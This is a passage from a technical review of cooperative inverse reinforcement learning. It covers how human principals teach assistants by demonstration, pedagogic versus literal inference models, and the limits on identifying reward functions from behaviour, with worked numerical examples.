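Still, the result complicates the design of assistants based on plain IRL. If the assistant responds as well as it can to expert behaviour, its users may have a reason to stop behaving like experts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the machine learn quickly. They add that wrong assumptions about users notoriously expose bugs in software.

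A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked whether the result arises only because the two players have different options. It does in the office-supplies game, but not in general. Suppose the assistant in that game could make 90 of one item or 45 of each, which are the principal's options multiplied by 45. A mixed batch would then never be worth more than 90 of the more valuable item. The assistant would need to know only which item was worth more, and an expert's choice would show that. In the two games below, the principal and the assistant have the same actions, and teaching still works better than acting as an expert would.

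### A path that visits both landmarks

Checking every possibility takes too much computation in larger games, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a rule for producing *instructive demonstrations* and tested it on a navigation problem with simulated principals.

The game is played on a grid with several landmarks. The principal and the assistant both know where the landmarks are, but only the principal knows θ, which gives each landmark a value between −1 and 1. A robot earns reward according to how close it is to each landmark. The principal steers the robot for the first half of the game, starting from the middle of the map. The robot is then moved to a random place, and the assistant steers it for the second half.

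The assistant uses maximum entropy IRL, which looks for a goal whose typical behaviour has the same *feature counts* as the demonstration. A feature count here is the total closeness to a landmark over a whole path. The principal's rule is to choose the path with the highest score:

score = reward of the path − η × (squared difference between the path's feature counts and those typical of the true goal)

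The second term penalizes misleading the assistant. The number η sets how much weight the principal gives this penalty, and when η = 0 the result is an ordinary expert demonstration.

Suppose there are two landmarks, worth 1.0 and 0.9. An expert drives straight to the first and stays there, which gives feature counts of 8 and 0 and a reward of 8. Another path visits both, with counts of 5 and 2 and a reward of 6.8. Noisy behaviour with this goal would sometimes lead to one landmark and sometimes to the other, so suppose its average counts are 4 and 3. The squared difference from those averages is 4² + 3² = 25 for the expert's path and 1² + 1² = 2 for the other. Each path's score is its reward minus η times this difference. With η = 0.1 the scores are 5.5 and 6.6, so the principal visits both landmarks. The expert's path would have shown the assistant little more than where the best spot was.

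Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 sets of reward values and ran the comparison with 3 landmarks and with 10. They measured how much reward the assistant lost by not knowing the true goal (its *regret*), how far its estimated values were from the true ones, and how much the behaviour implied by the two sets of values differed. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 landmarks, and the researchers took this as a sign that fewer values are easier to teach.

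Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the advantage came from showing the assistant only one path. It probably did in part, since the rule is designed to make a single path resemble the average of many. Several expert demonstrations from different starting points would also have covered more of the map, but the experiment did not compare against them. Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse, in *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment with their own code on a 10 × 10 grid. Over 50 runs, instructive demonstrations generally led to better estimates, but the results varied widely, especially for regret. They judged their results less conclusive than the original ones.

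Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the assistant expected the principal to be, using a parameter that works like β. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing, as with β = 0 in the coffee example. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts the same best path for many goals, so the principal cannot show which of them is right. Assuming some noise makes the predicted behaviour change more gradually with the goal, which is a reason to assume it even if the principal never makes a mistake.

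### Tomatoes for soup, a pause for a sandwich

Malik and colleagues found similar behaviour in their cooking game. They first looked at what plain IRL does when the principal wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The principal cooks as if alone. If the goal is a sandwich, bread and meat are equally good first steps. If it is soup, bread, meat and tomatoes are equally good. The principal picks at random among the good first steps, so bread has probability 1/2 for a sandwich and 1/3 for soup. After seeing bread, an assistant that began at even odds gives the sandwich a probability of only

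(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

In the optimal solution, the assistant starts with the meat, which both meals need. A principal who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, the one ingredient that can't go in a sandwich. A principal who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a lone cook's time, but two cooks with two rounds have four turns between them and a sandwich takes only three, so they can still finish it. Because a principal who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, the assistant infers that the goal is a sandwich and prepares bread.

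Both players have to use the same code, as with the taps on the counter. In the earlier plan for these recipes, bread stood for a sandwich and the assistant responded to a pause by doing nothing. With that assistant, a principal who paused to ask for a sandwich would end up with one slice of bread and some meat.

With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair of policies always made the right dish, while plain IRL failed up to half the time. To see which player was responsible for the difference, Malik and colleagues took a game with four recipes and combined four kinds of simulated principal with assistants trained for each kind. Two principals were *literal* and pursued the goal as if no assistant were learning from them. The other two were *pedagogic* and also chose actions to inform the assistant. Each type included one perfectly rational principal and one noisily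 rational principal.

| Principal | Right dish, averaged over the four assistants |
|---|---|
| Pedagogic, perfectly rational | 94% |
| Pedagogic, noisily rational | 91% |
| Literal, perfectly rational | 70% |
| Literal, noisily rational | 41% |

Most of the benefit came from the principal's teaching. Even an assistant trained for a literal, perfectly rational principal made the right dish every time when it worked with a pedagogic one who made no mistakes. Mistakes also did much less harm when the principal taught. In a follow-up with more kinds of principal, including some who tended to wait for no reason, pedagogic principals again did much better.

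### When no demonstration is good enough

A principal can't always fix the problem by teaching an assistant that expects an expert. Lazarski and Fisac show that the 0.6 in the kitchen is a case of a general limit. Suppose an action is optimal for two goals, k actions are optimal for the first goal, and m actions are optimal for the second. However rational the assistant assumes the principal to be, seeing the action can raise its belief in the first goal from b to no more than

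mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

In the kitchen, the sandwich has k = 2, the soup has m = 3, and b is 0.5, which gives 0.6 again.

The paper's example is a building game with two blocks already stacked and one more block for each player to place. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. Only one first move is right for the first shape (k = 1), but both are right for the second (m = 2). Suppose the principal wants the first shape and the assistant gives it a probability of 0.25. If the principal puts a block at the side, the assistant's belief rises only to 0.4, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the principal puts a block on top instead, the first shape can no longer be built. The players fail to build the first shape in both cases whenever the assistant's initial belief in it is below one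 third.

The players can solve this problem without any loss to either of them. If a principal who wants the second shape always started on top, a side move could signal the first shape. But this works only if the assistant expects the principal to choose moves this way.

### Whether people teach like this

The principals so far were simulated. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual assistants, one built on CIRL and one on plain IRL. Across all games, the CIRL assistant was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It had a clear advantage with five recipes and none with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL assistant.

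The study supports few firm conclusions. Each person played once with each assistant at each number of recipes, so the clear result comes from only 12 attempts per assistant. Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, and the games lasted only two rounds. The experimenters told participants which assistant was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not, so the study can't show whether people would teach without being prompted. Many participants, however, said they had behaved much the same way with both. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

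*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026, first presented in 2016) provides better evidence that people change their behaviour when they teach. In each of its two experiments, about 30 people did a task and about 30 others showed it to a partner. The first task was to walk to one of three marked goals on a grid. Some routes head towards two goals for most of the way, while others of the same length point to only one. Although reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway, people who were showing the task took the more distinctive route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing it.

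In the second experiment, some colours of tile were safe to walk on and others deducted points. People doing the task took efficient routes to the exit. People showing it wandered across several safe colours and went back and forth where two of them met. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm estimated the tiles' values better from the paths of people showing the task, even though it is designed for paths from people doing the task.

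But the two groups in the second experiment won about the same number of points despite these detours, so the experiment did not test whether people will sacrifice reward to teach, as the principal does with the paperclips. Ho and colleagues' model of showing also leaves out this trade-off. It favours the paths from which an observer would most confidently infer the goal, and has no separate term for the reward a teacher gives up by taking them.

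*Show or Tell?* (2020) found much less teaching in a game where players collected objects of different values. Most people who taught by demonstration played for the highest score, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. When these teachers played badly, the researchers found no clear strategy, such as picking up a single object to show its value.

One possible reason is that teaching well is hard. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, suggests that for complicated robot tasks, people may find it easier to give a near-optimal demonstration than an optimal lesson. A teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as how to do the task. In the office-supplies game, the teacher has to know that the assistant will switch to a mixed batch when its mean belief passes 4/9.

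## Should the assistant assume that it is being taught?

People who know that a machine is learning from them sometimes choose their actions to inform it and sometimes just do the task. The same action can mean different things in the two cases, so an assistant needs an assumption about which kind of person it is watching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the choice with a lawn. The assistant knows that walking on the pavement is fine but not whether walking on the grass is, and it watches the principal make one trip. Suppose it starts at even odds. There are four characters to consider, each of whom responds to the one before:

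- The *literal principal* (H₀) takes any good route. If the grass is fine, this principal uses grass or pavement with probability one half each. If the grass is off limits, it is always the pavement.
- The *literal assistant* (R₀) assumes a literal principal. When it sees the principal on the pavement, its belief that the grass is fine drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third.
- The *pedagogic principal* (H₁) chooses the route that best informs a literal assistant, and so always walks on the grass if the grass is fine.
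- The *pragmatic assistant* (R₁) assumes a pedagogic principal. When it sees the principal on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is off limits.

There could be more levels, starting with a principal who teaches the pragmatic assistant. In theory, a pair of players never does worse by moving up a level. But a pragmatic assistant infers too much from a literal principal, who may have taken the pavement for no reason at all, and a literal assistant infers too little from a pedagogic principal.

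### Where the ladder stops

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, proposed an equilibrium in which the principal's way of acting and the assistant's way of reading it already fit each other, so that climbing further changes nothing. Their principal is noisily rational:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The important addition to plain IRL's choice rule is b, the assistant's current belief. An action that corrects a mistaken belief has a higher Q-value because the assistant will be more useful afterwards. (The rule also includes the assistant's action, a_R, because Fisac and colleagues assume that people can see what a robot is starting to do before they commit to their own move.) The assistant uses the same formula to update its belief by Bayes' rule. This is circular, since Q depends on how the assistant will interpret the action,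 and that interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve for both together at each step, working backwards from the end of the game.

In one example, the principal wants soup, but the assistant at first believes the goal is salad. The salad needs spinach and the soup must not have any. On the second turn, the principal waits. A pedagogic principal who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so the pragmatic assistant infers soup and helps to finish it. A literal assistant that sees the same actions never works out the recipe.

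With four recipes and even starting odds, the simulated pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| Principal's β | Plain IRL | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The principals in the right-hand column behaved exactly as the assistant expected. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) also found that a pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner made the best pair, again with artificial agents on both sides. These results show how much an assistant could gain if people fit the model. Fisac and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people are good at finding such equilibria with one another, but acknowledge that a game can have several, as with the taps on the counter. When one code is more obvious, such as pressing a red button to ask for a red object,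 they expect people to settle on it, and they say assistants will probably need to allow for this.

### Which mismatch does worse

To see how a wrong assumption can reduce the reward, suppose the assistant now makes its own trip. Crossing the whole lawn earns 8 if the grass is fine and −8 if it is off limits. Cutting one corner earns 4 if the grass is fine and −1 if it is off limits, and the pavement always earns 0. Both assistants cross the lawn if they saw the principal on the grass. If they saw the principal on the pavement, the pragmatic assistant stays on the pavement. The literal assistant cuts the corner, because it believes the grass has a one-third chance of being fine, which gives an expected reward of 4 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3, or about 0.67.

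| Principal and assistant | Grass is fine | Grass is off limits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic and pragmatic | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Pedagogic and literal | 8 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Literal and literal | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Literal and pragmatic | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the averages come in this order in every game where the two players share a payoff. Writing U for that payoff,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

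The proof takes three lines, one for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with H₁.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, because that is what H₁ is trying to achieve.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with H₀.

The proof holds even if the pedagogic principal is a clumsy teacher, as long as trying to teach a literal assistant does no harm on average. It follows that a literal assistant with a pedagogic principal always does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with a literal principal.

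The ranking shows that the literal assistant's two payoffs lie between the pragmatic assistant's two, so its payoff depends less on whether the principal teaches. That doesn't mean the assistant should be literal. On the lawn, being pragmatic gains 0.5 over being literal with a principal who teaches and loses 0.5 with one who doesn't, so it is better on average if more than half of principals teach. In other games the break-even proportion could be almost anything.

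### Sixty people and eight reward functions

Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on real demonstrations. They reused the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people either did a task or showed it to a partner. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions, and a random guess would be right one time in eight.

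The pragmatic assistant needs a model of how people teach, and Milli and Dragan took theirs from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, a 2018 paper by Ho and others. In this model, the principal earns the ordinary reward for each step, plus κ times the increase it produces in a literal assistant's belief in the principal's true goal. Milli and Dragan used the settings that had best matched people's behaviour.

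As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were showing it. The theorem also predicts that the pragmatic assistant should do at least as well as the literal one with people who were showing the task, but it did slightly worse. That difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence that literal reading is better for teachers. But the experiment found no benefit with teachers to offset the pragmatic assistant's risk of doing worse with people who aren't teaching.

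When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated principals who followed the model, the pragmatic assistant did better than the literal one, as expected. So real teachers must differ from the model of them. One difference is that people vary in how much they teach. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of the people showing it. The rest, though asked to teach, apparently mostly just did the task. In a simulation where only 70 per cent of principals taught, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

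Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person mixes the two policies, acting pedagogically with probability α at each step. The best value of α for the group as a whole was 0.5, and the pragmatic assistant was 97 per cent accurate with simulated principals who had that value. When each simulated principal had the α of a real participant, accuracy fell to 90 per cent again. The group value was misleading because many individuals had an α close to 0 or 1.

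This doesn't fully explain the result, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge. Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic assistant still did better than the literal one in the simulations, but not with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal assistant copes better with these. Ho and colleagues saw a small example of such a departure in their first experiment. People who were showing a partner the way to one of the three goals took a swerving path on an average of 0.83 trials, against 0.26 for people who were just going there. The model of teaching had predicted no difference.

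### Why a better model of people may not help

The pragmatic assistant's inferences from the teachers' demonstrations did not improve when Milli and Dragan gave it a more accurate model of the principal. This was the mixed model, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model.

They prove that a model can even predict better and infer worse. Their example has two goals and three actions, which could be first moves in a kitchen. Suppose that an observer has records of nine meals:

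| Goal | Bread | Knife | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Soup | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A has the proportions exactly right. Model B is right about sandwiches but swaps the two proportions for soup, giving the knife 2/3 and the tomato 1/3. The nine records are four times as probable under model A, so it is the better predictor.

Bread and tomatoes reveal the goal under either model, so the two models lead to different inferences only after the knife. An assistant that starts at even odds and sees the knife gives soup a probability of 1/2 under model A and 2/3 under model B. Soup was the goal in two of the three meals that began with the knife. For those three meals, model A gives the true goals a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125, and model B gives them 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148.

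Model B does better here by luck. Soup was the goal in six of the nine meals, but the assistant started with even odds, and model B's error happens to make up for that. With the right starting odds, model A would also give soup 2/3. But all real models of people are wrong somewhere, and a model can gain accuracy by predicting things unrelated to the goal, such as how long people hesitate at the start. Fitting a model to the inferences instead of the actions would address this directly. Milli and Dragan note that the calculation is much harder, because every change to the model alters the probabilities of all the goals at once.

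### A goal the principal cannot reach

Lazarski and Fisac replied in July 2026 with an argument that first appeared in Lazarski's Princeton thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026). They argue that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate.

The argument is based on the building game, where the first shape needs both new blocks at the side and the second needs one at the side and one on top. If b is the literal assistant's initial belief in the first shape, then by this report's calculation its belief after a side block is at most 2b / (1 + b). When b is below one third, that belief stays below one half, and a principal who wants the first shape can't get it with either move.

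The pragmatic assistant escapes by working out what a pedagogic principal would do. Say that b is 0.25, so a side block raises the literal assistant's belief only to 0.4. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block costs 1. The pedagogic principal imagines a literal assistant that usually chooses the better reply but sometimes slips (with a β of 1). After a side block, this imagined assistant replies at the side 40 per cent of the time and on top 60 per cent. After a top block, it can be sure that the goal is the second shape, and it correctly replies at the side 88 per cent of the time. The principal's two moves are then worth:

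| Principal's move | If the goal is the first shape | If the goal is the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 | 2 × 0.60 = 1.20 |
| Top | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

A principal who wants the first shape should start at the side, and one who wants the second should now start on top, because the imagined assistant is more reliable after a top block. The pragmatic assistant does the same calculation, infers from a side block that the principal wants the first shape, and adds another side block. With a perfectly rational principal, this works for any b above zero, and the players don't need to agree on anything beforehand.

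Without the literal assistant's imagined slips, the two moves would be equally good for each goal and no code would emerge. The principal's rationality matters too. If the pragmatic assistant allows for a noisy principal, the same arithmetic gives it a belief in the first shape, after a side block, of 0.40 when β is 1, 0.55 when β is 2 and 0.86 when β is 5. When β is 1, it would still build the wrong shape.

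Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if the game is *action-separable*, which requires two conditions. First, the best signals for each goal must not be best for any other goal. Second, signalling must not reduce the reward the players can achieve, so they can still do as well as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The paperclip game fails the second condition because its principal gives up a little reward to teach. The first condition can't hold if there are more goals than actions, so it fails for a cook with ten recipes and four possible moves. Their algorithm checks both conditions and reports if either fails. They don't cover signals that only narrow down the possible goals, which they leave to future work.

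### Average success and reachable goals

The evidence for this reply is a calculated example with no human subjects. The example also leaves out odd moves, such as putting a block far away from the others, because they are very unlikely. Unforeseen behaviour seems to be what hurt the pragmatic assistant in Milli and Dragan's test, so the reply does not answer that part of their case.

The two arguments are compatible, however. With b at 0.25, the four pairs complete the right shape this often:

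| Principal and assistant | Wants the first shape | Wants the second shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic and pragmatic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic and literal | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Literal and literal | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Literal and pragmatic | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

The last column follows Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the worst pair is again a literal principal with a pragmatic assistant. Lazarski and Fisac are concerned with the other columns. With a literal assistant, a person who wants the first shape always fails, however they play. With a pragmatic assistant, the only people who fail are those who want the second shape and start at the side, and they could have succeeded by starting on top. Lazarski and Fisac call such an assistant *corrigible*, which here means that the person can always steer it to the right goal, not that it would let itself be switched off.

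Judged only by average success, the pragmatic assistant is the better choice in this game if more than a third of principals teach. If only one principal in twenty wants the first shape, the threshold rises to 89 per cent. As fewer principals want that shape, the literal assistant does better on average, but it still fails all of those who do. A designer who cares about them has a reason to prefer the pragmatic assistant even if most principals don't teach.

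That reason is strongest when the assistant has to act on a single observation and can't undo the result. If the same person came back wanting the same shape, a second side block would double the odds again, and the literal assistant's belief would rise past one half, to 0.57. Being able to steer the assistant is also little use to a person who doesn't know which move to make. People might discover that starting on top works, but nobody has tested this in the building game. For an assistant that sees many actions before it has to do anything drastic, Milli and Dragan's advice seems safer.

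### Working out whether someone is teaching

An assistant could also avoid the choice by inferring how the person teaches as well as what the person wants. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the assistant a joint belief over goals and teaching strategies, which it updates after each action. In the paper's example, a person points to one screw that counts as short, and a robot has to sort the rest. Some people point to the longest of the short screws, which nearly reveals the boundary, and others point to any short screw. Over 100,000 simulated users, the robot that inferred the strategy made fewer errors than robots that assumed one. It also did better over time when it started with a wrong estimate of how common each strategy was. But every simulated user used one of the two strategies the robot considered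 and never switched.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested a similar idea with people, using words instead of demonstrations. Participants played guides who advised tourists on picking mushrooms. A guide could see one patch and either name a mushroom to take ("instruction") or say what a feature such as spots was worth ("description"). Some tourists would visit only that patch, and others would go on to one or three more without the guide. The 99 participants who passed attention checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, as a good teacher should.

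Sumers and colleagues then measured how well different listeners would choose in future patches:

| Listener | Average reward per choice |
|---|---|
| Literal: takes the advice at face value | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide thinks only of this patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide is thinking four patches ahead | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, told how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 |
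| Pragmatic, infers how far ahead the guide is thinking | 0.94 |

This is the best evidence from people for pragmatic inference. Sumers and colleagues present the last listener as a way to reduce the risk that Milli and Dragan identified. That listener even outperformed the one that knew the tourist's plans, by a small but significant margin, because guides didn't always follow the theory.

This comparison favors pragmatic listeners more than Milli and Dragan's did. Its literal listener learns nothing about values from an instruction. It takes the named mushroom whenever it is available and otherwise picks at random. A literal assistant in a CIRL game would at least infer that the named mushroom was a good one. The experiment also did not test what happens with people who aren't teaching, because all participants were asked to be as helpful as possible.

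The benefit also came entirely from instructions, where pragmatic reading raised the average reward by 0.42, while with descriptions it lowered the reward by 0.07. The model assumed that guides would exaggerate if that would lead the tourist to choose better, for example by saying that spots were worth +2 when they were worth +1. Real guides nearly always told the truth, so the model of teaching was again wrong about people, and a listener that corrected for exaggeration did worse than one that believed them.

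### Helping people to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest leaving the assistant simple and making it easier to teach. The literal assistant also benefits from teaching, and a person can teach it better if they can tell what it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the learner indicate its current estimate of the right next action, so that the teacher could see part of what it had learned. They tested this in one study with a virtual character and another with a robot that signalled with its gaze, and found that such feedback can improve both people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot can do.

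Training the teacher is another option. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that guidance raised the quality of novices' demonstrations by 79 per cent for the skill they practised and by 64 per cent for other skills, and that the improvement lasted. Without guidance, most novices varied the direction of their demonstrations but not the size.

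## What can behaviour not reveal about a goal?

Different goals can call for the same behaviour, so part of the goal may stay hidden even if the principal teaches well and the assistant knows exactly how the principal teaches. Inferring the goal gets harder if the principal may be bad at pursuing it, and harder still if the assistant's model of how the principal behaves is wrong.

### Goals that look alike

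The simplest case is a constant. Take a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.9, and add 5 to the reward for every step. The total for every policy rises by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the best policy is still the best. (This works only if the steps go on whatever the person does. In golf, adding 2 to the reward of −1 per stroke would give the golfer a reason never to finish the hole.)

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

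R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. Let the potential Φ be 10 at the kitchen table and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Walking up to the table adds 9 to the person's reward, and walking away subtracts 10. The deduction comes one step later, so at the time of arrival it counts as 9 and cancels the bonus. Watching the person cross the kitchen can't show whether these extra rewards exist.

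Chance creates a similar ambiguity, because a rational choice depends only on expected reward. Suppose a drinks machine has one button that gives coffee or tea with equal probability, and the only alternative is water, which is worth 0.

| | Coffee | Tea | Pressing the button now | If the machine gave only coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee lover | 4 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Tea lover | −2 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

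The two press the button equally often, and if they are noisily rational they also make equally many mistakes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that there are no other ambiguities if the principal is noisily rational and the assistant knows β, γ and the transition probabilities. Two reward functions then lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, or by both. Such reward functions rank all policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one the assistant adopts, as long as it acts in the same surroundings with the same discount factor.

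A perfectly rational principal's behaviour can show which actions are best but usually not how the other actions compare. A noisily rational principal's mistakes help show how those other actions compare, because small mistakes are more common than large ones.

The condition about surroundings matters because an assistant may be useful precisely where things have changed. If someone repairs the machine so that it gives only coffee, the coffee lover should press the button and the tea lover should not, but their past behaviour doesn't show which is which. Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails if the transition probabilities differ at all, even in a single state. Two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can then rank the policies in opposite orders.

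Even a tiny change can have this effect, because the rewards in the table can be as large as we like. If the favourite drink is worth 101 and the other −99, pressing the button is worth 1 at even odds. When the chance of coffee rises to 51 per cent, pressing is worth 3 to the coffee lover and −1 to the tea lover. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem. An assistant that inferred the bonus at the kitchen table and then planned without discounting would count each visit as 9 − 10 = −1 and steer the principal away from the table.

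This qualifies Russell's point that reward functions transfer to new conditions better than policies do. A reward function that fits the commuter's tram journeys may not show which bus to take when the tram line closes, although the true one would.

An assistant can reduce the ambiguity by watching the principal in several settings, which it can create itself. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a game in which the assistant commits to a policy and the principal then responds to it. In one example, the assistant unlocks doors in a maze, so each of its policies gives the principal a different maze to walk through. If the principal always responds perfectly, the true reward function must make every response optimal in its own maze, so each new maze can rule out more candidate reward functions. In the paper's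 experiments, this approach estimated the reward much better than standard IRL. Similarly, the assistant could set the drinks machine to coffee only and see whether the principal still pressed the button.

A short list of possible goals also helps, provided the true goal is on it. An assistant that considers only soup and a sandwich doesn't have to distinguish the soup reward from shaped versions of it.

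### Wanting the opposite and getting it wrong

Observing people in new settings does not remove the ambiguity between what they want and how well they pursue it. Suppose someone turns an unmarked dial clockwise and the room gets colder. They may have wanted it colder and known how the dial works, or they may have wanted it warmer and thought the dial worked the other way.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, in general, an observer who knows a person's entire policy still cannot work out their reward function from it. The paper splits a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy, so further watching could not rule any reward function out.

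Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

| What the person wants | How the person plans | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since every reward is 0 | Does these things regardless of reward | Helping is pointless |
| To do exactly what they do | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Every slip was intended |
| To avoid doing what they do | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | It should stop them |

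Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual way scientists rule out absurd ones, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the table add almost nothing to the policy, so they are among the simplest. The true pair is also about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite and plans backwards. These results require a programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign. Counting computing time as well as program length does not rule out the pair in which the person wants nothing.

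Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true description of the planner would have to include facts like these. The result about the twin does not depend on this conjecture, and is more worrying because an assistant that picked the twin would work against the principal.

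CIRL assumes a human model, such as noisy rationality, instead of trying to learn the planner from behaviour alone. That assumption excludes the twin from the start, so the argument does not refute CIRL. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some such assumption has to come from outside the data. They call it a *normative assumption*, and note that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. If the person at the dial shivers, puts on a jumper and turns the dial back, we conclude that they wanted warmth because we assume that people dislike shivering and correct their mistakes.

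The principal could also say "I'm cold". But speaking is another action, and the backwards planner would say it while wanting the room even colder. The assistant can infer the goal from speech only if it assumes that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is modest, and the guides in the mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues nearly always told the truth. It is less reliable for questions about deeper values, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers can change with the order of the questions.

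Researchers can also narrow the possibilities by building known biases into the planner, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, or by learning a human model from data. With a known bias, though, the assistant also needs to know how strong the bias is in this person and this situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision for further evidence of their goal. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. If we could read her algorithm and see that it calls whenever the cards make a win likely, we would know that she wants the money. But we would first have to know which part of the algorithm, or of her brain, represents the cards.

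### How wrong can the human model be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much error an assistant's human model can contain before the inferred goal is wrong too. They assume the assistant has unlimited data and so knows the principal's policy. It adopts a reward function that would produce this policy if its human model were right. An error in the model is tolerable if every reward function the assistant could adopt in this way has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

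| Assumed principal | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person takes every action with some probability and the most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones | Only a wrong β |
| Perfectly rational | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without an error |

In a related model, the person balances reward against keeping their choices random. An error in this model also leaves the ranking correct only if the error is in the weight given to randomness.

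Suppose coffee is worth 2 to a person, water 1 and tea 0. They take coffee half the time, but take tea more often than water because the teabags are closer. A noisily rational model assumes that people choose better options more often, so it correctly identifies coffee as the favourite but wrongly ranks tea above water. An assistant using this model would choose tea for them when the coffee runs out. The error is worse for someone who wants to get up at seven but presses the snooze button most mornings. The assistant learns to let them sleep because it treats their most frequent action as the best one.

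With unlimited data and no fixed list of goals, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, and doubling every reward changes no decision. In the earlier coffee example, too high a β made the assistant overconfident because the assistant had seen only a step or two and had two goals on its list.

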